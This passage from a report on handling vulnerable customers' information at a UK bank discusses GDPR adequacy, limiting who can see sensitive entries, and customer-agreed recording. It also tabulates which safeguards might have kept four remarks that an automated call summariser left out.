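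The UK GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate" as well as limited to what is necessary, so recording less is not necessarily the safest course. A note that leads staff to keep phoning someone who can't cope with phone calls is hardly adequate for its purpose. An exact quotation may reveal a diagnosis, so the bank can keep it behind a link that only certain staff can open.

Deciding who should see the entry is harder. The FCA praises central systems that let staff across a bank see customers' needs, because customers then don't have to repeat them. But these systems also expose the information to more people. A sensible compromise is to show the instruction ("write, don't phone") widely and the reason for it to only a few staff.

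The customer can also help decide what the firm records about her. In *Know Your Customer* (2021), five financial-inclusion experts describe a manual process in which she and the agent agree on her difficulty, the support she needs and how the firm will store and use the information. The experts' impression was that this process captured at most half of vulnerable customers, which suggests that a bank can't rely on a formal conversation to find everyone. *Identifying and Supporting Financially Vulnerable Consumers in a Privacy-Preserving Manner* (2021) explores verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a customer holds and shows to firms when she chooses. These could reduce how much each firm stores, but they wouldn't record a remark she makes in passing.

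### Which safeguards would have saved the four remarks?

The table covers the case where the bank's summariser produced Summary A and the customer stated all four problems fairly plainly. The entries are judgments, not test results.

| Safeguard | Late fee | Lost job | £60 payment | Panic attacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | One small firm's account, without figures |
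| Transcript detector | If it covers complaints | Probably | If it covers disputes | If someone acts before the next call | Accounts from a bank and the FCA; no published miss rate |
| Linked quotations | No | No | No | No | Reasoning |
| Agent answers specific questions | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Reasoning; medical studies support review in general |
| Recording kept | Only if someone checks it | Only if someone checks it | Only if someone checks it | Only if someone checks it | Reasoning |
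| Copy sent to the customer | If she replies | If she replies | If she replies | Less likely, as she must raise them again | Reasoning |
| Comparison after later trouble | If she complains again | Yes, once she misses the payment | If she asks again | Too late to stop the first call | One review of 20 files |

Linked quotations help none of the four because Summary A contained nothing to attach them to. They would have helped if the summary had mentioned the fee but left out her anger.

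Speed matters most for the panic attacks, which have to reach her profile before anyone at the bank phones her again.
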